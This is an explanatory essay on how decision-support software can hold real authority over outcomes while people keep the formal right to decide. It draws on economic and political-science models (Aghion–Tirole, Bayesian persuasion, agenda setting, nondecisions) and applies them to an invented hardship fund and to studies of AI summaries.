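# When Decision Support Takes Over the Decision: How to Tell Whether an Algorithm or a Person Is in Charge

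## The right to decide and control over the decision

Decision support is software that helps a person choose. It may gather the evidence, narrow the options, score them or recommend one. Lenders use it to rate loan applicants, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, and welfare offices to pick out claims for checking. In most of these arrangements, a person such as a loan officer, doctor or caseworker has the right to decide and may refuse to sign. That person can keep this right but lose control of the outcome, even if no one changes a rule or a job description.

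The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Their examples all involve people. Shareholders have limited control over their company's board. Top executives may dominate the board, yet they often rubber-stamp the projects that divisions send up to them. The president of a country controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. In each case somebody could reverse a decision but usually does not. Aghion and Tirole attribute this to differences in information. A superior who knows much less than her subordinate does well to leave his choice alone, as long as they want roughly similar things.

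Formal authority is the recognized right to make or reverse a decision, and real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. A scoring system can have real authority without the private interests of Aghion and Tirole's subordinates (perks, career prospects, a dislike of hard work). It has real authority if outcomes follow its output and would have been different had the output been different.

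Separating real authority from formal authority is not necessarily a mistake. Aghion and Tirole argue that giving a subordinate real authority increases the subordinate's initiative but reduces the superior's control. Many organizations willingly let a spam filter make the final decision on nearly every message. The separation becomes a problem when an organization believes, and tells the people affected, that a person is deciding when no person is. In the extreme case, called de facto leadership, a system holds real authority over a whole class of decisions but formal authority over none of them.

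### What would show that a system is deciding?

A hypothetical hardship fund receives 1,000 applications a month for small grants to people in sudden need. A system removes 700 of them, shortlists the other 300, and recommends 200 of those for payment. One officer signs, and because the fund's rules give her the right to approve or refuse, the system formally decides nothing.

Suppose that this imaginary officer signs all 200 recommendations. Her signatures would look the same whether she had read every file and found every recommendation sound or had read none of them. If she strikes out five names, she has shown control over those five cases. The other 195 remain as ambiguous as before, and her refusals are not evidence that she controlled the decisions on the 700 applications that never reached her desk.

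The two officers differ in how each would have responded if the system had produced a different list for the same applicants in the same circumstances. If the payments would have changed with the list, the system has at least some of the control, regardless of who signed. If the payments would have stayed the same because the officer would have found the same 200 people through her own reading, she has control. This is hard to determine from records alone because it depends on events that did not happen.

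Job titles are no better than signatures as evidence of who decides. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a member of his new cabinet, and The Express Tribune (2025) reported that it would "manage and award all public tenders". A year later its role in tenders was still unclear, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026); the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development, with its specifications barely drafted. The presidential decrees behind the announcement had made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) summarizes a ruling by Albania's Constitutional Court, published on 9 November 2026, that described Diella as a platform without legal personality and found that the decrees had not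 appointed it to the Council of Ministers. (The court turned away the opposition's challenge without reaching its merits, and two judges dissented.) *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, a press article from the same month, still called it a minister. Diella has the title but no formal authority, and by the procurement chief's account it could not yet control any tenders.

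The system in the invented hardship fund is the opposite case. It has no right to decide, but 700 people a month get nothing because of its output.

### The parts of a decision

It is easier to tell who or what controls a decision with a more exact idea of what there is to control. Tan (2026) provides one in *Defining AI-Native Systems*. Tan writes about computer systems, such as software that schedules tasks or manages memory, and does not apply the idea to offices. It still applies fairly well there, partly because Tan allows the decider to be a human, a fixed rule or a learned model.

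Tan writes a decision point, where someone or something makes a choice, as a triple, $d = (X, I, J)$. Here $X$ is the set of options, $I$ is the information available when the choice is made, and $J$ is the criterion for ranking the options. A decider is anything that takes the information and returns an option, a map from $I$ to $X$.

For each shortlisted application in the invented fund, the officer's options are to pay or refuse. Her information is the file as it appears on her screen, including the recommendation. Her criterion is the fund's standard of need, as she understands it.

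In Tan's terms, one decision point *dominates* another if the outcome at the first determines the options, the information or the criterion at the second. The first decision determines what is to be decided at the second point, but does not make that decision. In Tan's software example, the choice of a storage architecture determines which algorithms a programmer can use, the algorithm determines which parameters exist, and a parameter setting determines which actions the running program can take.

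Screening, the removal of options or cases before a person sees them, is the plainest example. In the invented fund, the system has a decision point for every application, with the options "keep" and "remove". The officer has one only for the applications it keeps, which limits her control however careful she is. Even if she went against the system on every application she saw, refusing the 200 it recommended and paying the 100 it shortlisted without recommending, she would change only 300 outcomes and leave the other 700 as the system decided them.

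(This assumes that she cannot call back a removed application. If the fund's rules let her do so, she has formal authority over all 1,000. She would still need some reason to open a file that nobody has shown her.)

The number of cases fixed upstream shows where control lies, but one has to look at the rule behind the screening to learn whose control it is. Suppose that all 700 applicants in the example live outside the district that the fund serves, and that the fund's trustees wrote the residence rule themselves. Then the system has carried out a human decision, and the officer would have refused them all anyway. Now suppose instead that the system removed the same 700 because they scored low on a measure of need that it had derived from past cases in a way nobody at the fund has examined.

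### Five places where a system can take hold

The options, the information and the criterion each offer a way to control a decision from outside it. The choice itself is a fourth place, and the execution of the choice a fifth. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, make a similar point about research teams that include AI systems: whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives the others get to see can shape a decision without any right of final approval. They draw on an older scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which divides the work open to automation into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each function can have its own level of automation. (The scheme has no separate entry for setting the criterion, which is one reason to prefer Tan's triple here.)

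In the invented hardship fund, each of the five would look quite ordinary.

- **Information.** The system condenses forty pages of bank statements into the line "income stable". The applicant lost her job last week. The officer judges the case honestly and gets it wrong, because the case she judged was the one on her screen.
- **Options.** The form lets the officer pay the full amount or refuse. A half payment would suit many applicants, and the form has no button for it.
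- **Criterion.** The system sorts the shortlist by the size of each applicant's debts. The trustees meant the fund for people in sudden need, which is a different group, but debt is what the officer sees at the top of every page.
- **Choice.** The system marks an application "pay", and the officer's signature follows as a matter of routine.
- **Execution.** The officer approves a grant and the payment software holds it back for a further check. Until the money moves, her approval has changed nothing for the applicant.

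A system that controls one of these places does not always control the outcome, because the person may have another route. If the officer in the example telephones applicants, she has information that never passed through the system, and the misleading summary matters much less. If she can write "pay half" in a comments box and the finance team acts on it, the missing button is only a nuisance. A system has firm control over a decision when it controls part of it and the person has no independent route to that part. Two organizations could therefore install identical software and differ in who decides.

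The question "who has authority here?" is therefore usually too coarse. Zheng and colleagues treat authority as specific to an action, so the same participant may have permission to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign or escalate, in any combination. In their example, a "critic" in a team of AI agents may identify a problem but have no authority to stop the work. Similarly, the officer in the invented fund can refuse a payment but can't stop the screening that produced the list.

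### Cases and rules

Case-level authority is control over the outcome of a single case. Rule-level authority is control over the criteria, thresholds and settings that apply to all cases, and it includes the power to withdraw the system. A person can have one kind of authority without the other.

A manager at the invented fund has never opened an application. One month she decides that the threshold for the shortlist is too strict and lowers it, and the shortlist grows from 300 to 400. The officer now sees a hundred people whom the system would have removed. The manager has done more to change who might get help than the officer could with a month of careful reading. The officer reverses ten recommendations a month, and those are real decisions that matter greatly to ten households, but they don't change the system's settings. The next month it recommends the same sort of case, and the officer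 has to reverse it again.

Tan makes nearly the same distinction, between *occupancy* (who executes a decision) and *revision authority* (who may change how it is made). Tan's example is a learned model that picks which data to drop from a computer's fast memory. The model makes every individual choice but cannot change how it chooses, since people install and maintain it. Tan concludes that occupancy without revision authority is not autonomy at all, and calls such a model merely "an expensive resident". Tan also observes that decisions about single cases are very frequent and each matters little to the system as a whole, while decisions about the system's design are rare and matter a great deal. The hardship fund, for example, screens 1,000 applications a month and might revisit its threshold once a year.

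By Tan's standard, a system could settle every case and still be far from in charge. That seems right as long as somebody actually uses the power to revise the rule. But Tan defines revision authority by who *may* change the rule, which is again formal authority, this time over the rule rather than over each case. The difference Aghion and Tirole described between having a right and effectively using it can therefore arise here too. Suppose the invented fund's trustees have the right to set the threshold, but every January they accept the value the software supplier proposes because none of them could say what a different value would do. They keep formal authority over the rule, but real authority has gone to the supplier if people there choose the number. If the system resets its own threshold from past data and nobody reviews the result, real authority has gone to the system. Tan would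 call that last arrangement "self-tuning", the lowest level on a scale of autonomy, below systems that rewrite their own code or redesign themselves.

Ordinary technical details can settle who controls the rule in practice. Tan points out that the boundary between a parameter and code is a matter of convention, because the same threshold can be stored in a settings file or in the program itself. The choice has practical consequences for an organization, though. The manager of the invented fund can easily edit a settings file, but to change a number in the program she needs a programmer and perhaps a new contract with the supplier, and she may not know that the number exists.

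People sometimes stay in charge because they can switch the system off. This matters a lot, because the power to withdraw a system is the strongest form of rule-level authority. But people can lose that power in practice while keeping the right to use it. The invented fund has one officer. If it withdrew the system tomorrow, she would have to handle 1,000 applications a month, and payments would slow drastically or stop. The trustees could still vote to withdraw it, but whether they could live with the result depends on staff, skills and time, which are not part of any statement of who holds the right to decide.

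## Control of the evidence

Aghion and Tirole support their account of real authority with a small mathematical model of a boss and a subordinate. Neither is lazy or careless, and the boss can overrule the subordinate whenever she likes, but the subordinate can still end up making most of the decisions.

### Why it can be sensible to sign

The boss (the "principal") and the subordinate (the "agent") can carry out one project or none. They start with at least three candidates that look identical. For each party, at least one is so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing.

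Both then try to find out what the projects are worth, and learning is all or nothing. The principal learns every payoff with probability $E$, and the agent with probability $e$. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite and can ignore his proposal. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she has to accept or refuse it without knowing better. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

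$$u_P = E \cdot B + (1-E) \cdot e \cdot \alpha \cdot B - g(E)$$

- $B$ is what her own favourite project is worth to her.
- $\alpha$ is the share of $B$ that she can expect from the agent's favourite. It lies above 0 and goes up to 1. In the simplest version of the model it is the probability that both have the same favourite.
- $g(E)$ is the cost of her attention, which rises ever more steeply as $E$ grows.

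The uninformed principal does best to approve the agent's favourite, because it is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, while refusing it is worth nothing and picking blindly would probably lose money. The agent has real authority in these cases, which make up a share $(1-E) \cdot e$ of the total.

In the invented hardship fund, the officer is the principal and the system is the agent. Suppose the system has the relevant information in 90% of cases ($e = 0.9$). The table shows what happens to the 300 shortlisted applications if the officer finds that information for one file in five, and if she finds it for only one in twenty.

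| Illustration, $e = 0.9$ | $E = 0.2$ | $E = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Officer informed, $E$ | 0.20 (60 cases) | 0.05 (15 cases) |
| System's information alone, $(1-E) \cdot e$ | 0.72 (216 cases) | 0.855 (about 257 cases) |
| Neither informed, $(1-E)(1-e)$ | 0.08 (24 cases) | 0.095 (about 28 cases) |

The fund might hardly notice the difference. If $B = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, its payoff, before subtracting anything for her attention, is $0.2 + 0.72 \times 0.9 = 0.848$ in the left column and $0.05 + 0.855 \times 0.9 \approx 0.82$ in the right. She understands a quarter as many files, and the payoff falls by about 3%. If $\alpha$ were only 0.5, the payoff would fall by about 15%, from 0.56 to about 0.48. But $\alpha$ does not appear in $(1-E) \cdot e$, so if the officer reads equally little, a badly aimed system settles just as many cases as a well-aimed one.

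What $\alpha$ does affect is how much she wants to read. Differentiating the payoff with respect to $E$ gives the condition for her best level of attention:

$$(1 - \alpha e) \cdot B = g'(E)$$

The left side is what the officer gains from a little more attention, and the right side is what she gives up for it. With $\alpha = 0.9$, improving the system from $e = 0.5$ to $e = 0.9$ cuts the gain from $0.55B$ to $0.19B$. The better system therefore settles more cases both because it has the information more often and because the officer has less reason to look for her own.

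Time pressure has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who starts investigating only after the proposal arrives, while delay reduces the project's value. The shorter the project's useful life, the sooner she stops investigating and approves, and if $\alpha$ is high enough, she approves without checking. The officer of the imaginary fund is in a similar position, since a grant for sudden need loses value each week she spends on the file.

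An uninformed principal is not always helpless, though. Aghion and Tirole explain in a footnote that her formal authority becomes entirely useless only because their model assumes that even a project she would not have chosen is no worse for her than no project. If one possible proposal would do her real harm, she can refuse to sign until the agent shows her evidence that rules it out. This works if the information is "hard", meaning that she can easily verify it once she has it. "Soft" information, which she can't verify, is only a suggestion. In the fund example, the line "income stable" is soft, but adding a link to the last three payslips would bring it much closer to hard.

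### When the agent is software

Since a system has no private interests, $\alpha$ has to represent the fit between the system's objective and the organization's. Suppose that the invented fund's system learned from past approvals. It then picks out applicants who resemble those the fund has paid before, while the trustees want to reach people in sudden need. $\alpha$ reflects how much these two groups overlap. A boss can sometimes raise an agent's $\alpha$ by offering a bonus large enough to make it worthwhile to recommend what she wants. To raise a system's $\alpha$, someone has to change the data, the target or the settings.

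A second difference makes the loss of control a worse bargain. In Aghion and Tirole's model the agent puts in effort until

$$(1-E) \cdot b = g_A'(e)$$

where $b$ is his private benefit from his favourite project and $g_A$ is the cost of his effort. The less the principal interferes, the harder he works, so she gets some initiative in return for the control she gives up. A system's $e$ depends on its data and design and does not rise because an officer has stopped reading. The fund in the example would save her time and gain nothing else. (The people who maintain the system might respond to her, but probably in the wrong direction: if nobody ever questions the output, they have one reason fewer to improve it.)

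In the model, an uninformed agent prefers to say so and recommend doing nothing, which is why the bottom row of the table is separate. A typical scoring system instead returns a score for every application, including those about which it has no useful information. Unless the system flags those applications, an uninformed officer will treat its recommendations on them like the rest. She then follows the system in every case she does not understand, a share of $1-E$, which is 0.8 or 0.95 in the illustration instead of 0.72 or 0.855. Whether she should still sign depends on how bad the extra recommendations are.

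Nor does the organization necessarily get to choose $\alpha$. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction between formal and real authority to commercial language models, which their vendors train towards values such as safety and honesty before anyone else can use them. An organization can rewrite its prompts and workflows, but it can't undo that training. Park represents the limit as a budget $\kappa$ for how far the model's recommendations can move from their starting point. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If a model recommends one of two options with probability $p_0$ under a neutral prompt, then getting it to favour the other requires at least

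$$\kappa \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1/2}{p_0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1/2}{1-p_0}$$

This comes to about 0.51 at $p_0 = 0.90$, 1.61 at 0.99 and 2.76 at 0.999. A strong starting tendency is therefore much harder to reverse than a mild one, even when the organization has a legitimate reason to reverse it.

Park tested this on 20 two-option scenarios with OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, using Llama both before and after the vendor's training. The trained Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context called for it, and the leading commercial models were at least as rigid. The Llama comparison is the stronger evidence because the vendors of GPT and Claude do not release untrained versions, so Park had to infer the limit from those models' behaviour. Organizations sometimes want this rigidity, for instance when a model is under pressure to recommend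 something unsafe. But where the vendor's priorities differ from the organization's, there is part of the gap in $\alpha$ that the organization cannot close.

### Conclusions without their evidence

Aghion and Tirole treat information as something a person either has or lacks. In an office, people usually receive it as somebody else's conclusion. Herbert Simon, the economist and organization theorist, called such conclusions decision premises, meaning the statements from which a person reasons to a choice. Simonsen, in *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, explains that there are two kinds. Factual premises are claims about how things are, and value premises are goals and moral or legal constraints. Simon's example is a park foreman who must choose between cutting grass, planting, mending roads and clearing up. He might take it as a fact that the roads will last another winter, and as a value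 that safe roads matter more than tidy lawns. Anyone who supplies those two premises has largely settled what he will do, without giving him an order.

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for the way premises lose their supporting evidence as they move through an organization. Somebody examines a body of evidence, draws a conclusion and passes on only the conclusion. The next person can trust or distrust it but has no evidence with which to correct it. After several people have passed it on, a weak inference looks the same as a strong one.

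An AI summary does this in a single step. In the invented fund, the officer receives "income stable" as a factual premise, with all the doubt removed.

In a business example from Hill's (2026) *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, an analysis finds, with moderate confidence, that option A is best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. After some summarizing, this becomes a statement that the analysis identifies option A as optimal. Each person or system along the way may have summarized reasonably, but the executive who approves option A does not know what it depends on. Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition" and distinguishes it from mere shortening, since a long report can obscure conditions that a single sentence could keep. Hill offers a theory without data and accepts that the problem is older than AI. AI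 may increase the number and speed of the summaries and make them appear more complete.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured some of what gets lost or changed when language models summarize text. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, they had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, then used another model to classify each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The class changed in 21.86% of cases on average. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was markedly closer to the first third of the text than to the middle third, which would matter for any file whose bad news comes late.

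The 21.86% is less serious than it sounds, because most of the changes were into or out of "neutral", where a classifier's label can easily flip. Complete reversals between positive and negative occurred in at most 4% of summaries for any model and type of text. The models were also small or old (GPT-3.5-turbo was the best known), so the rates may not hold for current ones. Alessa and colleagues did not measure whether a reader of the summary would have decided differently from a reader of the original.

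### Persuasion without a false statement

A summary can be free of errors and still determine the decision. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show how much influence a truthful report can have. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, and so convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He decides how to investigate (which tests to order, whom to subpoena), but by law he must report the full result truthfully.

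With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since the chance of guilt is 30%, which is less than half. With an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a partly informative investigation, which always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and points to guilt with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent.

If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, all 30 get a report pointing to guilt, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge therefore sees 60 such reports, each with exactly a 50% chance of being about a guilty person, which is just enough for her to convict. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favour, but he could also avoid the tie by making the report very slightly more reliable.) The other 40 reports correctly point to innocence and lead to acquittal. Without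 being lied to, the judge convicts 60 people even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

The judge also gains nothing from the investigation, so all of its benefit goes to the prosecutor. If she acquitted everyone without seeing the reports, she would be right about 70 defendants. With the reports, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is also 70.

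Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender doesn't need elaborate evidence. Whatever he can achieve with any investigation, he can achieve with one that produces only a recommended action, which the receiver will always follow. The judge would then agree with the recommendation in 100% of cases while being entirely rational.

The result needs several assumptions, and for decision-support software they fare very differently.

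The prosecutor must commit to a method in advance and then report whatever result it gives. This assumption is hard to believe of many human advocates, but it fits software rather well, because a deployed system with fixed settings applies the same procedure to every file. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention a rating agency that chooses a scoring procedure for hospitals as a case where commitment is plausible.

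The prosecutor has an aim and chooses, from all possible investigations, the one that produces the most convictions. A summarizer has no stake in the outcome, and one that drops details at random would be unlikely to hit on the most persuasive selection. The assumption of an aim becomes realistic if people tune the system towards a particular response. Suppose the supplier of the invented fund's software tests several styles of summary and keeps the one after which officers most often accept the recommendation. The supplier is then doing roughly what the prosecutor did, perhaps without thinking of it as persuasion.

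The prosecutor controls all the evidence the judge receives. An unexpected witness would upset his plan. Similarly, an officer who telephones applicants would get evidence that the algorithm doesn't control.

*A receiver who knows the method.* The judge knows the odds of 3/7 and 4/7 and discounts the report accordingly. Kamenica (2019) describes decision makers who understand how the information is produced and respond to it rationally. Few officers could say how a summarizer chooses its lines. This failure is the worrying one, because the judge's knowledge holds the prosecutor to 60%. If she wrongly believed that a report pointing to guilt was always right, he could use a test that points to guilt for everybody, and she would convict all 100.

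The judge must also start from the right base rate and update her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Real readers do neither reliably. Outside evidence would lower the 60% figure and ignorance of the method could raise it, so it is not a forecast or an upper limit for software.

### Experiments with AI summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how readers respond to AI summaries in search results. They showed 2,004 participants mock search results on four publicly debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance and assigned participants at random, so differences between the groups are good evidence of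 the summaries' effects.

Summaries moved people's attitudes in the direction of the summary, by 0.25 standard deviations for summaries about benefits and 0.27 for those about harms, compared with no summary. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 60% of the people who saw a summary were on its side of the control group's average, compared with 50% if summaries had no effect. Summaries about harms also shifted what people said they intended to do (by 0.21) and which policies they supported (by 0.23). Summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either.

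Position also mattered, though less. A summary about harms moved attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations when it was at the top instead of in the middle. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge would draw the same conclusion from the same sentence wherever it appeared, provided she read the whole page. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller preregistered experiment in which order had a stronger effect. It randomly varied whether 278 participants saw Amazon's AI summary or the customers' reviews first, and whether these were positive or negative. Whichever came first anchored the participant's opinion of the product. Reviews could later displace an opinion formed from a summary, but a summary could not displace one formed from reviews. Participants said they preferred the reviews, and often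 underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

Xu and colleagues recorded attitudes and stated intentions, and Wang and colleagues recorded opinions of products, so neither experiment tested people who were deciding a case. A caseworker's training and duty to get it right might make her harder to sway, but she might be easier to sway if she sees hundreds of summaries a month and has come to trust them. Xu and colleagues found that summaries generally influenced people more if they already trusted AI. Still, the two experiments make it doubtful that she could detect the influence by introspection, and they give a practical reason to let her see the documents before the summary.

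### A reason to decide otherwise

The judge had the right to acquit after a report pointing to guilt, but she could not tell the 30 innocent people from the 30 guilty ones because the investigation had produced the same report for both. Her right to acquit therefore did not help the innocent. An officer working from a summary can be in the same position. This suggests judging who controls the evidence by whether the officer could have found a reason to decide otherwise in what she saw.

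The criterion applies only to cases where such a reason existed. If an application is sound, an officer who finds nothing against it learns nothing about her own control. The test therefore has to start from the full file. In the invented fund, suppose page 38 of the bank statements shows a severance payment, but the summary says "income stable". If the officer saw only the summary, the answer is no, and the system's selection of evidence settled the case whatever she thought of it. If the summary linked to page 38, the answer may be yes.

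A yes means that the officer could have exercised control, though she may not have done so. It also requires more than access. Hill asks whether the grounds for a decision are "accessible, intelligible and challengeable" to the person who authorizes it, and a file can be accessible without being intelligible or challengeable. An officer with two minutes to read forty pages of transactions could not realistically have found the severance payment, even with access to every page.

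## Control of the options and the criterion

Suppose the officer in the invented hardship fund has all the time she needs. She reads the forty pages, finds the severance payment and concludes that the applicant should get £500, but the form on her screen allows only £900 or nothing. She knows the case thoroughly and still can't do what she thinks is right, so she pays £900, and the records show that she agreed with the system.

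### Take it or leave it

Political scientists call control over which proposals come to a vote "agenda control". Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled it for local referendums on public spending, such as votes on school budgets. An official, the "setter", makes one proposal, which the voters accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes and the setter can't change, such as last year's budget or zero. The setter wants to spend as much as possible. (He may have good motives. Romer and Rosenthal mention a school superintendent who sincerely believes that his service is important for the community.)

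Take a single voter whose ideal is 50 and whose fallback is 30, and assume that she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If she refuses, spending is 20 below her ideal. A proposal of 70 is 20 above it, so she accepts anything up to 70. A setter who wants 100 therefore proposes 70 and gets it. More generally, if her ideal is $m$, the fallback $q$ lies below it, and the setter wants some higher amount $s$, the outcome is

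$$x = \min(s,\; 2m - q)$$

He gets only 55 if the fallback is 45, but 90 if it is 10 and the full 100 if it is 0. If the fallback is 50 or more, she will not accept any increase.

The voter has complete information and makes no mistake, yet at 70 she is as badly off as if she had refused. Her right to refuse protects her only from outcomes worse than the fallback.

The exact figures depend on her disliking spending above and below her ideal equally, but Romer and Rosenthal's main result requires only that each voter has one ideal level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the spending that voters approve, and may increase it. In one of their examples, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge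 is in worse condition, although in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

In the fund example, the officer's ideal is £500 and her fallback is nothing, so she would accept any sum up to £1,000. Because she would sign for either £100 or £900, her approval is very weak evidence that the amount is right. Suppose the fund instead paid £300 immediately to everyone on the shortlist. Refusing would then leave the applicant with £300, and the officer would accept nothing above £700. She would have more control over the amount, even though her powers and the software had not changed.

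Software can have this effect without having an aim. But a setter with an aim picks the most extreme proposal that will pass, while a carelessly designed form might offer any amount. The model therefore shows how extreme a proposal a reviewer would accept, not which proposal she will get. The two are the same if whoever designs the form has an interest in the result, as when the supplier earns a fee on every pound the fund pays out.

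### Amendments and other proposals

Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's power to "barriers to entry" in making proposals. If the voter can amend the proposal, she changes 70 to 50 and the setter loses his advantage. For the officer in the example, a box where she can type an amount would have the same effect.

But the power to amend does not help the voter if nobody makes a proposal. Suppose the setter wants 35 and the fallback is again 30. He knows that the voter would amend any proposal to 50, which is 15 away from his ideal, while the fallback is only 5 away. He therefore does best to propose nothing, which leaves the voter with nothing to amend.

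Another proposal helps only if it comes from someone with a different aim. The same setter can offer 70 again, since the fallback is still 30. If a rival wants spending as low as possible, the two will keep improving on each other's offers until they reach 50. But if the rival also wants 100, and cares only about the amount, neither has a reason to go below 70. An officer who clicks "show more options" is usually asking the same setter again. She would probably learn more by asking the applicant how much he needs.

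With several voters, repeated proposals can even increase the proposer's control. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the results of earlier votes. She ends up with her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the voters think ahead and she can't commit to future proposals. The result holds when there are many ways to vary a policy, as in dividing money among groups. It does not extend to a lone officer choosing one amount, who can refuse every offer and keep the fallback. A committee that keeps sending a budget back to the same planning software might be more vulnerable than that officer if the software optimises for an objective the committee's members don't share.

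In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The 1978 version assumes a single vote, full turnout and a setter who knows exactly what the voters want. Some of this structure fits office software better than politics, because a screen with two buttons is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Limited menus also have advantages. Romer and Rosenthal note that a controlled agenda always produces a decision, while open majority voting can cycle among options without settling on one. An officer with 300 files may also be glad not to work out every amount herself.

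### Cases that never come up

The setter who does best by proposing nothing has a counterpart in an older debate about political power. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticized researchers who looked for power only where people were making decisions and so overlooked "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They had introduced this second "face" of power a year earlier in "Two Faces of Power".

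Screening has a similar effect. In the invented fund, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are refused before the officer sees a file, so she never has to decide on them. They get nothing whether or not anyone intended this. *Nondecisions and Power*, a critique from 1975, objected that Bachrach and Baratz had not separated covert control from "mobilization of bias", the way established values and procedures favour some people over others. The distinction matters for the remedy, because the trustees can confront a manager who secretly raised the threshold to save money, but if the threshold was the supplier's default setting, perhaps nobody at the fund knows it exists.

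Screening is in one respect easier to study than town politics. A grievance that nobody dared to raise may leave no trace, but a screening system can store a file and a score for every applicant it removes.

To see what the officer can and cannot correct, suppose that 300 of the 1,000 applicants really meet the fund's standard, and that 210 of them are on the shortlist. The other 90 are among the 700. Let $s$ be the share of qualifying applicants who survive the screening and $r$ the share of the survivors whom the officer pays. Then the share of all qualifying applicants who get a grant is

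$$s \times r = 0.7 \times r$$

An officer who never makes a mistake has $r = 1$. She pays the 210 and correctly refuses the other 90 on her list, but 30% of the people the fund exists to help still get nothing. If the trustees checked a sample of her decisions, they would find no errors. A second officer would not help either, because reviewing the shortlist can remove people the system wrongly kept but can't bring back people it wrongly removed. Some of the 90 eligible people who were removed might appeal, though people in sudden need are not well placed to do so. The fund can estimate how many people were wrongly removed only if it has a reviewer check some of the removed files.

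Bachrach and Baratz also give a reason not to read too much into smooth approval, which they call the "rule of anticipated reactions", following the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only bills that most members will like, Congress may pass all of them without the president having any power over it. Similarly, if the imaginary fund's system has learned to shortlist what the officer would approve after reading the file, her approvals may reflect her control over the system. This interpretation fails once she stops reading the files, because the system then learns from her signatures on its own recommendations instead of from her judgment of the files.

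### From a word to a number

To remove 700 applications, a system has to rank them by something it can measure. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often begins when an institution translates what it cares about into something measurable, before anyone makes a final decision. For example, the institution may look at a person's expected cost instead of their need, or at a score instead of their merit. Each of these measures is a proxy, or stand-in, and somebody has to choose it.

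The trustees of the invented fund wrote "sudden need" into their rules, but no database records it. The supplier therefore uses the amount that each applicant will probably cost the fund over the next year, which the system predicts from past payments. The system predicts £1,100 for an applicant who has had three grants and will probably ask for more, and £150 for one who lost his job last week and has never asked anyone for help. Both predictions may be accurate, but the officer sees them in a column headed "Need", with the first applicant near the top and the second near the bottom.

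More data would make the predictions more accurate without helping the second applicant, because the error is in the criterion. An audit that compared predicted with actual costs would find the system in good order. The officer can correct for the proxy if she knows that "Need" stands for cost, and if the second applicant is on her list at all. (Under EU law, producing a score can itself count as the decision, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.)

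Ji's main argument is about the people affected, and it borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person "opts" when she faces a life-changing choice that she can't undo and knows what she is giving up. She "drifts" when small steps or the momentum of a procedure lead her into a new life, and she "converts" when coercion moves her to new values. Ji claims that with AI systems, people can appear to opt because they apply, accept, comply or fail to appeal, when in fact they are drifting or converting. A long list of options doesn't protect them if they can't examine the terms in which the system presents it.

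Ji therefore criticizes two common safeguards. Human oversight usually concerns whether the caseworker judges well, not whether the person she is judging can question the terms. "Recourse" means telling someone what to change to get a different result, usually without questioning the target. In the fund example, the honest advice to the man who lost his job would be to build up a longer history of grants.

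One objection is that human procedures also fix categories in advance. The phrase "sudden need", used by the trustees in the invented example, excludes people who have been poor for years, and paper forms have boxes too. Oregon, one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, is a rather extreme case. The state calculated how much a school district could levy without a vote from a base that depended on the district's spending in 1916, plus 6% a year. In the 1970s that formula, which involved no software, still determined what voters would get if they rejected a school budget.

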